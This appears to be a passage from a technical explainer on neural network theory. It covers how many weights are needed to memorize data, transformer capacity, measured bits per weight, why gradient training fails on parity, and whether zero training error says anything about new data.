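- 3.5w₁ + 2.5w₂ + 1.5w₃ + 0.5w₄ = 1, so w₄ = −8

Nothing in the proof favours 0.5 over any other distance. Moving the biases changes the output weights and also what the network does between the examples:

| Distance of each bias below its input | Output weights | Output at 2.5 |
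|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −3, 2, 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2, −8, 12, −8 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 10, −120, 1100, −9880 | −56 |

All three networks fit the four examples exactly. (At a distance of 1, each bias after the first coincides with the previous input, but the system is still triangular.) The network in the top row joins neighbouring examples with straight lines, so it outputs −1 halfway between two examples labelled −1, while the network in the bottom row outputs −56 there.

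The weights are large because, with a distance of 0.1, the curve keeps its old slope for nine tenths of the way to the next example and can be corrected only in the last tenth. Each correction must therefore be about nine times as steep as the last, in the opposite direction. Twenty points with the same spacing and labels of 1 and −1 would need weights above 10¹⁹.

Zhang and colleagues remark that the smallest eigenvalue of the triangular system, which here equals the distance between bias and input, can give reasonable bounds on the weights. The eigenvalue is not enough by itself, because the system is not symmetric. In this example, an eigenvalue of 0.1 would limit every output weight to 20 if the system were symmetric, but the largest weight has an absolute value of 9,880.

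### How small the network can be

A network with a single hidden layer needs nearly one unit per example if it must be able to fit every possible data set. If N examples lie along a line and their labels alternate between 1 and −1, the output has to switch between rising and falling N − 2 times. Each ReLU unit adds at most one corner along that line, so the network needs at least N − 2 units.

A network needs fewer units when the inputs are less awkwardly placed. In 1988 Eric Baum proved that N/d threshold units (rounded up) are enough for two-class labels if the inputs are in general position, meaning that no flat cut passes through more than d of them (recounted in Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021, *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*). A cut can pass through any d chosen inputs, and two parallel threshold units, placed just on either side of it, pick out those d inputs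 and no others. The rarer class has at most N/2 inputs, so dividing it into groups of d takes about N/(2d) such pairs. Two-class labels on 50,000 inputs with 2,352 coordinates therefore need only 22 units, but each unit has 2,352 input weights, so the network still has about one weight per example.

Adding a second hidden layer reduces the number of units needed, provided only that the inputs are distinct. Yun and colleagues prove that two hidden ReLU layers of width 2√N can fit any N examples with one numerical label each, so 2,000 units per layer are enough for a million examples. They also show that this width is the smallest possible up to a constant factor, since two layers of 706 units fail on some data set of a million examples. For ImageNet's thousand classes, hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units are enough. Two layers of width 2√N have 4N weights between them, so this construction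 also uses more weights than examples.

### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Sejun Park and colleagues were the first to fit N examples with fewer than N weights, using on the order of N^(2/3). Vardi and colleagues reduced this to about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, for inputs that lie in a ball and are separated by a minimum distance. Their network is 12 units wide but very deep, and it works like a lookup table stored in a few very large numbers.

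It begins by projecting the inputs to a line, as the network of Zhang and colleagues does, and stretches the line so that neighbouring inputs are at least 2 apart. It then divides the examples into about √N groups of about √N each. For each group, it joins the rounded positions end to end into one long number, u, and the labels into another, w. Suppose a group has positions 12, 37 and 58 with labels 4, 1 and 7. In decimal notation, u is 123758 and w is 417. For an input at position 37, the network finds the input's group and looks up u and w. It compares 37 with the first position in u, which is 12, and then with the second, which matches, so it outputs the second digit of w, which is 1.

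The actual network uses binary digits and reads them with the tent map from the previous section. Applying the tent map to a number between 0 and 1 moves its binary digits one place to the left and flips them if the leading digit was 1. Repeating the map therefore brings each digit to the front in turn.

This construction needs fewer parameters because all the groups share the layers that read the long numbers stored in the weights. It needs about √N pairs of these numbers and about √N layers to read them. The table compares the constructions for a million examples, each with 100 coordinates and a single label.

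| Construction | Condition on the data | Hidden units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one hidden layer | Distinct inputs | 1,000,000 | 2,000,100 with shared input weights, 102 million without |
| Baum, one hidden layer | General position, two classes | 10,000 | About 1 million |
| Yun and colleagues, two hidden layers | Distinct inputs | 4,000 | About 4.2 million |
| Vardi and colleagues, very deep | Separated inputs | A multiple of 3,700 | A larger multiple of 3,700 |

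### The lower bounds

The number of weights cannot go much below √N, because a network's VC dimension limits its memorisation capacity. Memorisation capacity is the largest N for which the network can fit every labelling of every set of N distinct inputs. VC dimension requires this for only one set of N inputs, so capacity cannot exceed it, as Yun and colleagues point out.

Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that a ReLU network with W weights has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W². To fit N arbitrary labels, W must therefore be at least a constant times √N. For networks with L layers, a later VC dimension bound of order W·L·log W implies that about N/L weights are necessary, up to logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues construct networks with about this many weights that fit the labels. With a fixed number of layers, the number of weights needed is again roughly proportional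 to the number of examples.

The weights must also store the information in the labels. A network of fixed architecture with W weights of B bits each has at most 2^(WB) settings. N yes-or-no labels can occur in 2^N combinations, and each combination needs its own setting, so WB must be at least N. A network with 1,000 weights could fit a million arbitrary labels only if each weight had at least 1,000 bits. With the usual 32 bits per weight, it would need at least 31,250 weights.

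Vardi and colleagues prove that if each weight has about B digits, with B no larger than √N, then about N/B weights are necessary and sufficient to fit N labels, up to logarithmic factors. They acknowledge that weights with so many digits are hard to implement on real machines. At any fixed precision, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to N, so the √N result does not apply.

The minimum distance between inputs matters for a similar reason. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that at least (N − 1)/2 weights are necessary to fit every set of N distinct inputs, however close together. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, show how the requirement changes with the distance δ. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 with a fixed number of coordinates, and C possible labels, they construct networks for which

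(width × depth)² × log(width) is at most on the order of N · (log(1/δ) + log C).

Here log(1/δ) is roughly the number of digits needed to tell two inputs apart, and log C is roughly the number needed to write down a label. If δ shrinks no faster than a power of N, the product of width and depth only needs to be about √N, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million examples, that could mean 10 units in each of 100 layers or 100 units in each of 10 layers. Both networks have 1,000 units, but the wider one has about 100,000 weights and the deeper one about 10,000. Once δ is exponentially small in N, the lower bounds imply that the number of weights must grow in proportion to N.

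### Fitting the neighbourhood of each example

A network that fits the data exactly can still give very bad outputs a short distance from a training input. The steepest of the four-point networks outputs −1 at 3, as it should, but 48.5 at 3.05. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many more weights a network needs if it must give the correct label throughout a ball around each training input. The paper expresses the ball's radius as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between inputs with different labels. At ρ = 1 the balls around the closest two differently labelled inputs would touch, and no continuous function could give the correct label throughout both.

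If ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), robustness requires no extra weights, and about √N are still enough. This range is tiny in practice. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images with 2,352 coordinates each, it ends at about 0.00000008.

The number of weights needed rises steeply for larger balls. Kim and colleagues give data sets for which the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units. At ρ = 0.5 and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is 588 units and about 1.4 million weights in the first layer alone. Their construction for this range of ρ uses on the order of Nd²ρ⁴ weights, or about 17 billion before constants and logarithms. The true worst-case requirement lies between these bounds, and real images may need far fewer weights.

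### Transformers

Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have received less attention. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) identifies only one earlier capacity result for them, from 2018. There are several results for transformers, which seem to contradict each other because they differ in what the network must store.

*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) considers N sequences with one label each, made of tokens (words or pieces of words) whose vectors keep a minimum distance from each other. A transformer can fit all N labels with about √N weights, and a lower bound of the same order shows that this is nearly optimal. The length of the sequences hardly affects this number, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If every token in a sequence of length n needs its own label,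 the number rises to about √(nN).

Madden and colleagues find that a transformer needs many more weights, about nω, where n is now the number of distinct contexts (the text before the word to predict) and ω is the size of the vocabulary. Their transformer has to reproduce a whole probability distribution for each context. Each distribution contains ω − 1 free real numbers, and a model whose output varies smoothly with its weights needs at least as many weights as there are numbers to match them all. A million contexts and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about 50 billion weights. A one-layer transformer can do this with a number of weights within a constant factor of nω.

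If each weight has a fixed number of digits, a transformer needs a number of weights proportional to N to fit even one label per sequence. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, both for transformers that answer at once and for those that write out intermediate steps first. They also find that some transformers cannot fit certain data at any size. Without intermediate steps or information about position, a transformer gives the same output for a symbol repeated twice as for the same symbol repeated five times, because the average of identical vectors doesn't depend on how many there are. Encoding each token's position removes this obstacle.

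Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, bound the VC dimension of transformers with a simplified form of attention, in which each position attends only to its best matches. With L layers, W weights and inputs of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most on the order of L·W·log(TW), which grows only logarithmically with input length. They also construct transformers that nearly reach this bound.

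### Measured storage per weight

All of these bounds concern the best possible weights. To measure how much trained language models store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model assigns a high probability to a sequence, the model can be used to encode that sequence in fewer bits, and the bits saved count as stored information. The researchers added up the bits saved over the data set and enlarged the data set until the total stopped growing.

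The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For instance, a model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Weights with 16-bit precision stored 3.51 bits on average and those with 32-bit precision stored 3.83, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Training used a little over a fifth of the bits available at 16-bit precision, and it did not store information in the extra bits the way the √N constructions do.

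Other measurements give different constants:

- Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits per weight for synthetic facts that the model saw 1,000 times each. Rounding the weights to 8 binary digits cost nothing, while rounding them to 4 left 0.7 bits.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers trained on random labels.
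- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and reports at least 2 bits per weight on one model with 1.5 billion weights.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, summarises the earlier work as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. The number of bits per weight depends on the task and the training, and is lower for random labels, so any conversion between bits and weights may be unreliable.

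The newest measurement appears at first to break the proportional rule. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the smallest width that stored all of them. From 45 to 49,920 facts, this width grew only logarithmically. For 49,920 facts, a width of 19 was enough, and the attention and feed-forward layers had 4,617 weights, fewer than one for every ten facts.

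However, the model also has a table of 19 trained numbers for each of its 16,643 entities and relations, or about 316,000 weights. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, which is 2.2 bits per weight with the table included. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for all the larger data sets, with signs of levelling off. They suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates implied, but their own count over all weights is close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li found. We would also expect this from the counting argument, since the weights had fixed precision and had to store the information.

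In their experiments, measured capacity depended heavily on training. When they tuned only the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the number of examples per step, the smallest sufficient width grew roughly as N^0.75. It grew logarithmically only when they also tuned other settings, such as the penalty on large weights. Training also converged much more slowly near the smallest sufficient width, so they allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. Morris and colleagues describe their own figure as a lower bound because gradient descent may miss weights that would store more.

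## How to check whether gradient training can find such a network

Gradient descent can miss weights that exist. This matters less when the goal is only zero training error, because a large network has a great many interpolators, or weight settings that fit every training example exactly, and any of them will do. Predicting new cases well requires weights that come close to the rule behind the labels, and whether training has found them needs a separate check.

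### Fitting the data in the worst case

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for many scheduling, routing and packing problems that have no known efficient method. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is NP-hard to train even a single ReLU, which means finding the weights w that minimise the average of (max(w·x, 0) − y)². This is surprising because one ReLU is almost a linear model, as *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) points out, and fitting a linear model by least squares is easy.

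*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (Manurangsi and Reichman, 2018) gives a short proof that encodes a covering problem as a training set. An example of such a problem is whether k fire stations, chosen from a list of sites, can serve every district in a city. The ReLU has one weight for each site and two extra weights. Further training examples keep one of the extra weights close to 1 and the other close to a tiny number ε.

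- Each district supplies an example with label 0. The ReLU's input is 1 plus the weights of all the sites that serve the district, so at least one of those weights has to be well below zero.
- Each site supplies an example with label ε. The ReLU's input is ε plus the site's weight. A weight of 0 fits this example exactly, while a weight of −1 gives an output of 0 and a squared error of ε².

Opening a station therefore adds ε² to the squared error, and the total can be as low as kε² if and only if k stations are enough. A weight of −0.5 adds as much error as −1, because the ReLU outputs zero for both, so training cannot reduce the error by half-opening a station. An efficient training method that always found the lowest error would solve the puzzle.

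If a single ReLU fits all the data exactly, linear programming can find it efficiently, because each positive label requires w·x = y and each zero label requires w·x ≤ 0. With two ReLUs, a positive label may come from either unit or both, and the number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the number of examples. Goel and colleagues prove that finding the weights is NP-hard for any fixed number of units greater than one, even when a network of that size produced the labels.

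Accepting an approximate answer helps only if the allowed error is large. For inputs and weights of length at most 1, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that brings a single ReLU within ε of the lowest possible error, but its running time includes a factor of 2 raised to a constant times 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 2¹⁰⁰ if the constant is 1. Under an assumption about the hardness of a graph problem, no algorithm is substantially faster for all ε.

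These results concern worst-case data and a network whose size is fixed in advance. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) observe that the difficulty disappears when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. If the hidden weights are random and stay fixed, the units' outputs on the n examples will usually be linearly independent, and choosing the output weights is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 50,000 random units would be enough. This resembles the one-unit-per-example construction of Zhang and colleagues, except that the units are random rather than carefully placed. Livni and colleagues warn that such a network will overfit in any reasonable scenario, so being easy to train is not evidence that it will predict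 well.

### Local minima in small networks

A local minimum is a point where every small change of the weights raises the error. It is called spurious if the error is lower elsewhere. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) looked for such points in a setting that should favour training. The inputs are normally distributed, and their labels come from a known network that sums k ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors. Gradient descent then trains a second network, with n units, to match those labels. It uses the exact expected error, so a small or unlucky sample cannot explain a failure.

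Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of k and n up to 20. Wherever a run stopped with an error well above zero, they used a computer to check, without rounding errors, that the slope was almost zero and the surface curved upwards in every direction, which proves that a spurious minimum lies close by. When k and n are equal, such minima exist for every k from 6 to 20, and runs ended in them more often as the networks grew. For k below 6, every run seemed to reach zero error. One extra unit made failures much rarer, and with two or more extra units no run got stuck, although Safran and Shamir note that larger networks might still have such minima.

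*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that, for much wider networks with piecewise linear activations such as the ReLU, the loss has no bad local valleys, meaning that no region of the weights is cut off from lower loss by a ridge on all sides. The theorem doesn't give the number of steps gradient descent would need to reach that lower loss.

### Why very wide networks fit the data

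In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error when the network is wide enough. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler described training in the limit of infinite width using what they named the neural tangent kernel. Simon Du and colleagues, and separately Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, proved convergence for networks of finite width.

The central idea is that in a wide network no single weight has to move far. Take a hidden layer of m ReLU units, with output

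f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ max(wᵣ·x, 0)

where each aᵣ is fixed at 1 or −1 and training adjusts only the wᵣ, which start at random values of typical size 1. Suppose the only input is x = 1 and the output has to rise by 1. About half the units are active, and each of them has to move its weight by only 2/√m. That is 0.2 with 100 units and 0.02 with 10,000. On the way, about 4% of the units switch off in the narrower network and about 0.4% in the wider one.

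While few units switch on or off, the output changes almost in proportion to the movement of the weights. The network then trains almost like a linear model whose features are the gradients at the starting weights. Let u be the list of errors on the n training examples. A small step of size η changes it to approximately

(I − ηH) u

where I is the identity matrix and H is an n-by-n table called the Gram matrix. Its entry for two examples is the dot product of the output's gradients at those examples, so it measures how much a step that corrects one of them also moves the other. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is λ, every step shrinks the errors by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.01, a thousand steps leave about 0.00004 of the original error.

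*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) proves convergence at this rate for networks with one hidden layer, as long as λ stays above a positive bound. If one input appears twice with different labels, two rows of H are identical, so λ is zero and the network can't fit both labels. Two nearly identical inputs make λ small and training slow. The result doesn't otherwise restrict the labels, which is consistent with the observation that real networks easily learn random labels.

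The width is needed to keep H from changing much during training. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the argument to deep networks by showing that H becomes more stable as the layers get wider. *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the required width as polynomial in the number of examples and finds that training converges to a minimum-norm interpolator.

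A polynomial width can still be enormous. The widths in the paper on deep networks are very large by its own account, whereas in realistic networks the number of weights, rather than the width, is a large constant multiple of n. If the width had to grow even as n², CIFAR-10 would need layers of 2.5 billion units. Practical networks fit their data with far fewer, so the widths that the theorems show to be sufficient are probably much larger than necessary. According to the same paper, its result concerns only training loss, and existing proofs cover only cases where methods with fixed features would work as well.

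### A rule that gradients barely reveal

Parity is the standard example of a rule that a small network can compute but gradient training cannot find. Choose a subset S of d input bits. The label is 1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1, and −1 if the number is odd. XOR is the case of two bits. Write s for the sum of the bits in S. The label has to alternate between 1 and −1 as s goes from 0 to d, and the corner-by-corner recipe for curves gives

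h = 1 − 2 · max(s, 0) + 4 · max(s − 1, 0) − 4 · max(s − 2, 0) + …

with d ReLU units in one layer and no output weight larger than 4. For 30 bits, 30 units are enough.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a ReLU network to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset S of d uniformly random input bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d units, which is more than enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

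They explain the failure by asking how much the gradient depends on S. Write p(x) for the network's output and g(x) for the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. For half the expected squared error, the gradient is

E[p(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]

and the first average is the same for every target. Information about S can enter only through the second, which measures how strongly each component of g correlates with the target h.

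Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. They behave like perpendicular unit vectors, and there are 2ᵈ of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of one component of g with all the parities add up to no more than the average square of that component. The average over targets is therefore at most this amount divided by 2ᵈ. Adding up the components gives

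variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ

where G² is the average squared length of g. For d = 30 the bound is about 10⁻⁹ G². A deeper or wider network may change G, but it cannot change the factor 2ᵈ.

The part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most the square root of this bound, about 0.00003 G. A gradient averaged over B examples has a random error of roughly G/√B, which is larger than that part until B reaches about a billion, roughly the number of different 30-bit inputs. At d = 50, the part that depends on the target is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, even when the average has no sampling error.

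Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, for the unknown members of S, and Gaussian elimination usually recovers S from slightly more than d examples. Gradient training did much worse on a parity task in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018). They generated 13-by-13 grids, coloured each of the 169 squares black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on 1,000 new ones. It could memorise the training images because it saw them repeatedly. In the experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the inputs came from the whole distribution, so memorising did not help and accuracy stayed at chance.

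### Statistical queries and their limits

A general argument about parity uses Michael Kearns's statistical query model. The learner queries the average of a bounded function of the input and label and receives a value within a tolerance τ of it, without seeing any individual examples. Gradient descent on the whole data distribution fits this model, because each component of the gradient is such an average.

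Suppose τ = 0.01. By the Pythagorean argument above, a query can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² = 10,000 parities. For every other parity, an answer that ignores the target is within the tolerance, so one query may rule out no more than 10,000 candidates. With 30 bits, eliminating every candidate takes about 107,000 queries, and with 60 bits it takes more than 10¹⁴. Kearns proved that no efficient statistical-query method learns all parities.

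The argument depends on the learner seeing only imprecise averages. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The network needs special starting weights, which do not depend on the target. These weights make the gradient steps carry out the other algorithm, which for parity could be Gaussian elimination. The result also holds with a small amount of noise in the gradients.

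Batch size matters because the gradient from one example can contain the details of that example, whereas an average over many contains little more than correlations. Abbe and Sandon measure the obstacle to learning by the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, computed on a batch of m examples. For parities on d bits, this is about 1/m + 2⁻ᵈ. It is close to 1 when m = 1, which does not rule out learning, but about a millionth for a batch of a million and d = 30. With large enough batches and slight noise, gradient descent fails on parity from any starting weights.

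Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to run another algorithm in this roundabout way. Training normally starts from random weights, which treat all input bits alike. If noisy gradient descent fails to learn the parity of a random subset of bits, it therefore also fails for a typical fixed subset of the same size. They conjecture that random starting weights are enough to make training fail even without noise, so the universality theorem is a weak reason to expect ordinary training to find a parity.

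For some other rules, switching from gradient descent to another algorithm would not help either. A network with one hidden layer of threshold units can compute an intersection of half-spaces, a rule that answers yes when the input lies on the correct side of each of several flat boundaries. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict all such rules, even if it is allowed to return a different kind of predictor. Zhao cautions that the result involves no assumptions about how the data are distributed, so it does not show that practical networks cannot be learned.

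### Short parities, uneven inputs and hints

Parity is much easier to learn when S is small. There are only 4,060 subsets of 3 bits out of 30, compared with about a billion subsets of any size, so the gradient depends far more on the target. Abbe and Sandon find that noisy gradient descent can learn parities of k bits efficiently only if k stays fixed as d grows. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that standard networks of bounded size need on the order of d^(k−1) steps on fresh examples. Researchers have proved this for some forms of noisy gradient descent. At d = 30, ignoring constants, that is about 900 steps for k = 3 and 20 trillion for k = 10.

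A wider layer can replace some of the data. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies an idealised learner that sees only noisy gradients. A layer of about k units can represent a parity of k bits once S, the set of those bits, is known. To discover S, the number of fresh samples multiplied by the effective width must be about d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. Effective width is the number of substantially different features in the hidden layer, so a thousand near-copies of one unit add almost nothing to it. With d = 100 and k = 4, the product is a million, which could mean 100 features and 10,000 samples. A network just large enough to represent the parity may therefore be too small for gradient training to discover S.

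Even a long flat stretch in the error curve is not enough to show that training has failed. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) describes a study by Boaz Barak and colleagues in which stochastic gradient descent moved gradually towards the right bits while the error stayed flat, and then the error dropped abruptly.

The input distribution also matters. Suppose there are 30 bits, 15 of them in S, and each is 1 with probability 0.1 instead of one half. Among inputs where a given member of S is 1, the average label is −0.8¹⁴, or about −0.044. For a bit outside S, it is 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.035. With uniform inputs, both averages are zero, but here tens of thousands of examples are enough to tell the two kinds of bit apart. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, proves a general bound under which the gradient can be more informative when the inputs are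 concentrated on fewer values. Experiments on Learning with Errors, a problem used in cryptography, supported this conclusion.

Labels for intermediate steps can help too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to take k small images of lines and output the parity of the number that sloped one way. A network also trained on the slope of each line did better after 2,500 steps than one trained only on the final answer did after 20,000. As k grew, the network without the slope labels stopped making visible progress.

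Most practical tasks probably resemble the easier cases. Abbe and Sandon point out that the objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network already computes something slightly related to that colour, which gradient descent can then strengthen. They present this as a belief about images and sounds, so it would need checking for a new kind of task.

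### Flat saddle points

The parity argument does not involve spurious local minima, and a target can be hard to learn even when there are none. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Zach Furman and colleagues, September 2026) shows this for tree tensor networks, which are trees of small units that each multiply their inputs together and form weighted sums of the products. Such a tree can compute any logical formula that uses each variable once, including every parity, so gradient descent cannot learn all of its targets in a polynomial number of steps.

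Furman and colleagues prove that every local minimum has zero loss if its weights have the smallest norm of any that compute the same function. Training with infinitely small steps preserves this condition if the starting weights satisfy it. The theorem assumes squared loss and a target that the tree can represent exactly. Without these assumptions, spurious minima can occur.

The remaining obstacles are saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads down. The loss can be very flat near them, even when it has no spurious local minima. Suppose the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯wₙ)², which has none, and every weight starts at 0.1 with a step size of 0.1. With two weights, the product passes 0.8 after about 30 steps. With 16 weights, the slope at the start is about 10⁻¹⁵, and training needs about 70 trillion steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the early steps would be too small to change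 the weights.

For the parity of all n input bits, Furman and colleagues find a similar saddle at a point where the tree gives both answers equal weight whatever the input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For n = 32 and r = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. They suggest that such saddles make the hard targets hard, but have not proved it. Their theorems do show that a landscape without spurious minima does not guarantee efficient training.

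Training can be slow even without saddles, as with the six-point polynomial in the first section. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give another example, a linear layer that has to find where a curve, sampled at n points, changes slope. The correct weights repeat the pattern 1, −2, 1, but the number of gradient steps needed to learn them grows at least as fast as n^3.5. For 100 points, that is about 10 million steps, ignoring constant factors.

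### A test with a known answer

On a real task, a high error could mean either that the network cannot represent the rule or that training failed to find it. Labelling the data with a known network, as Sandbrink and colleagues did, removes this ambiguity.

1. **Build the source.** Write down a network for a rule like the one of interest, such as the parity network above, and use it to label random inputs. Copy its weights into the network to be trained and confirm that the error is zero, which also catches programming mistakes.
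2. **Train from many random starts at the original size.** Record how often the training error comes close to zero. A single run reveals little, because Safran and Shamir's failures depended on the starting weights.
3. **Increase the width.** Try one extra unit, two extra units, and then twice and ten times the original size. If training error now reaches zero, the small network was hard to train, though it could represent the rule.
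4. **Measure test error on fresh inputs.** Zero training error with test error at chance, as in the grid experiment, means that training has found an interpolator but not the rule. Repeat the run with new examples at every step, so that the network cannot lower its error by memorising.
5. **Vary the difficulty.** For parity, start with two or three relevant bits and increase the total number d. If the d^(k−1) conjecture describes the network, doubling d should roughly quadruple the number of steps for three bits. Use this trend to decide how long to wait before calling a flat curve a failure.
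6. **Change the input distribution.** Make some bits rarer, or supply intermediate labels. If training now succeeds with the same network and rule, the original inputs gave the gradient too little information.
7. **Compare gradients directly.** At the same starting weights, compute the gradient for two different targets on one batch of inputs, and then for one target on two batches. If changing the target makes no more difference than changing the batch, the batch is too small for the gradient to reveal the target.

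The choice of source network affects the outcome. Livni and colleagues mention positive results for data generated by networks with randomly connected weights, but consider the assumptions behind those results unlikely to hold in practice. A source with random weights is therefore a convenient first test, but a source built from the steps the real task is thought to require is more relevant.

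## How to check whether a perfect fit says anything about new data

Abbe and Sandon's experiment with black and white grids showed that a network can have zero training error and still make useless predictions. Zero training error is evidence about new cases only when combined with an assumption about the labels or further information about the trained network.

### Perfect fits that disagree elsewhere

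Suppose inputs are three bits long, so that there are eight possible inputs, and five of them are in the training set. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three yes or no, so eight different rules fit all five examples. By the interpolation theorem of Zhang and colleagues, a small network can compute any of these rules. For each unseen input, four of the rules output yes and four output no, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer either label.

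The no-free-lunch theorem extends this observation to every learning method. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a form of the theorem in which all methods do equally well on average if every possible labelling counts equally. In the three-bit example, every method, including gradient descent and a rule that always answers no, gets an average of 1.5 of the three unseen inputs right.

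*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites a worst-case result that for every method there is a data source on which it will probably return a classifier with a high error. Averaging over all possible labellings shows why. Suppose a source draws inputs uniformly from 2n possibilities and the method sees n examples. At least half of the possible inputs are missing from the sample, and on average the method mislabels half of those. Its average error is therefore at least 25%, so at least one labelling gives it an expected error of 25% or more. Some network computes that labelling perfectly, but its existence does not help the method find it.

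The averaged form assumes that every labelling is equally likely, as if each input's label were chosen by a coin toss. One input's label then carries no information about another's. For 30-bit inputs, programs of up to a million bits can produce fewer than one in 2 to the power of a billion of the possible labellings, so almost all labellings lack any usable pattern. Wilson argues that real data instead favour rules that a short program can compute.

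Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, make a similar point about the worst-case form. A proof that every method does badly on some source does not show that the method in use will do badly on a given task, such as recognising the images in CIFAR-10. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the target.

### Interpolators built to fail

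In the no-free-lunch argument, the method is given and the target is chosen to make it fail. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, fix the data distribution and look for an interpolator that does badly on new data. They consider distributions with two classes of inputs in the d-dimensional unit cube, where inputs from different classes are at least a distance c apart and the probability of any region is at most r times its volume.

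Yu and colleagues prove that for every such source and every sample of N examples, some network with on the order of d + √N · ln(Ndr/c) weights fits all the examples but classifies at most 51% of new cases correctly. They construct it by modifying the lookup table of Vardi and colleagues so that it returns the label −1 for a set of inputs that all have the label 1 and do not occur in the sample.

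Such networks exist however large the sample is, because the theorem holds for every N. The condition on volume matters because, if a source produced only ten different inputs, a large sample would contain all ten, and any interpolator would be right on new cases.

A small number of weights does not show that a perfect fit will carry over to new data either, since about √N weights can be enough to fit N arbitrary labels. The theorem proves only that there is a network that fits the sample and gets the labels outside it wrong. Building that network deliberately requires knowing the correct labels outside the sample, so the theorem does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

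Yu and colleagues also show that if a method always returns interpolators of width at most w, then there is a source with more than w input coordinates on which its networks never exceed 51% accuracy, whatever the sample. This applies to all the narrow, deep constructions, including the 12-unit-wide network of Vardi and colleagues. The result concerns only some sources, so a narrow network may still predict well on a particular task.

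The bounds on sample size use W, the smallest number of weights that is enough to fit almost every sample from a given source, however large the sample. Such a number exists because finitely many small neighbourhoods cover all the inputs, and one network can give the right label throughout each of them.

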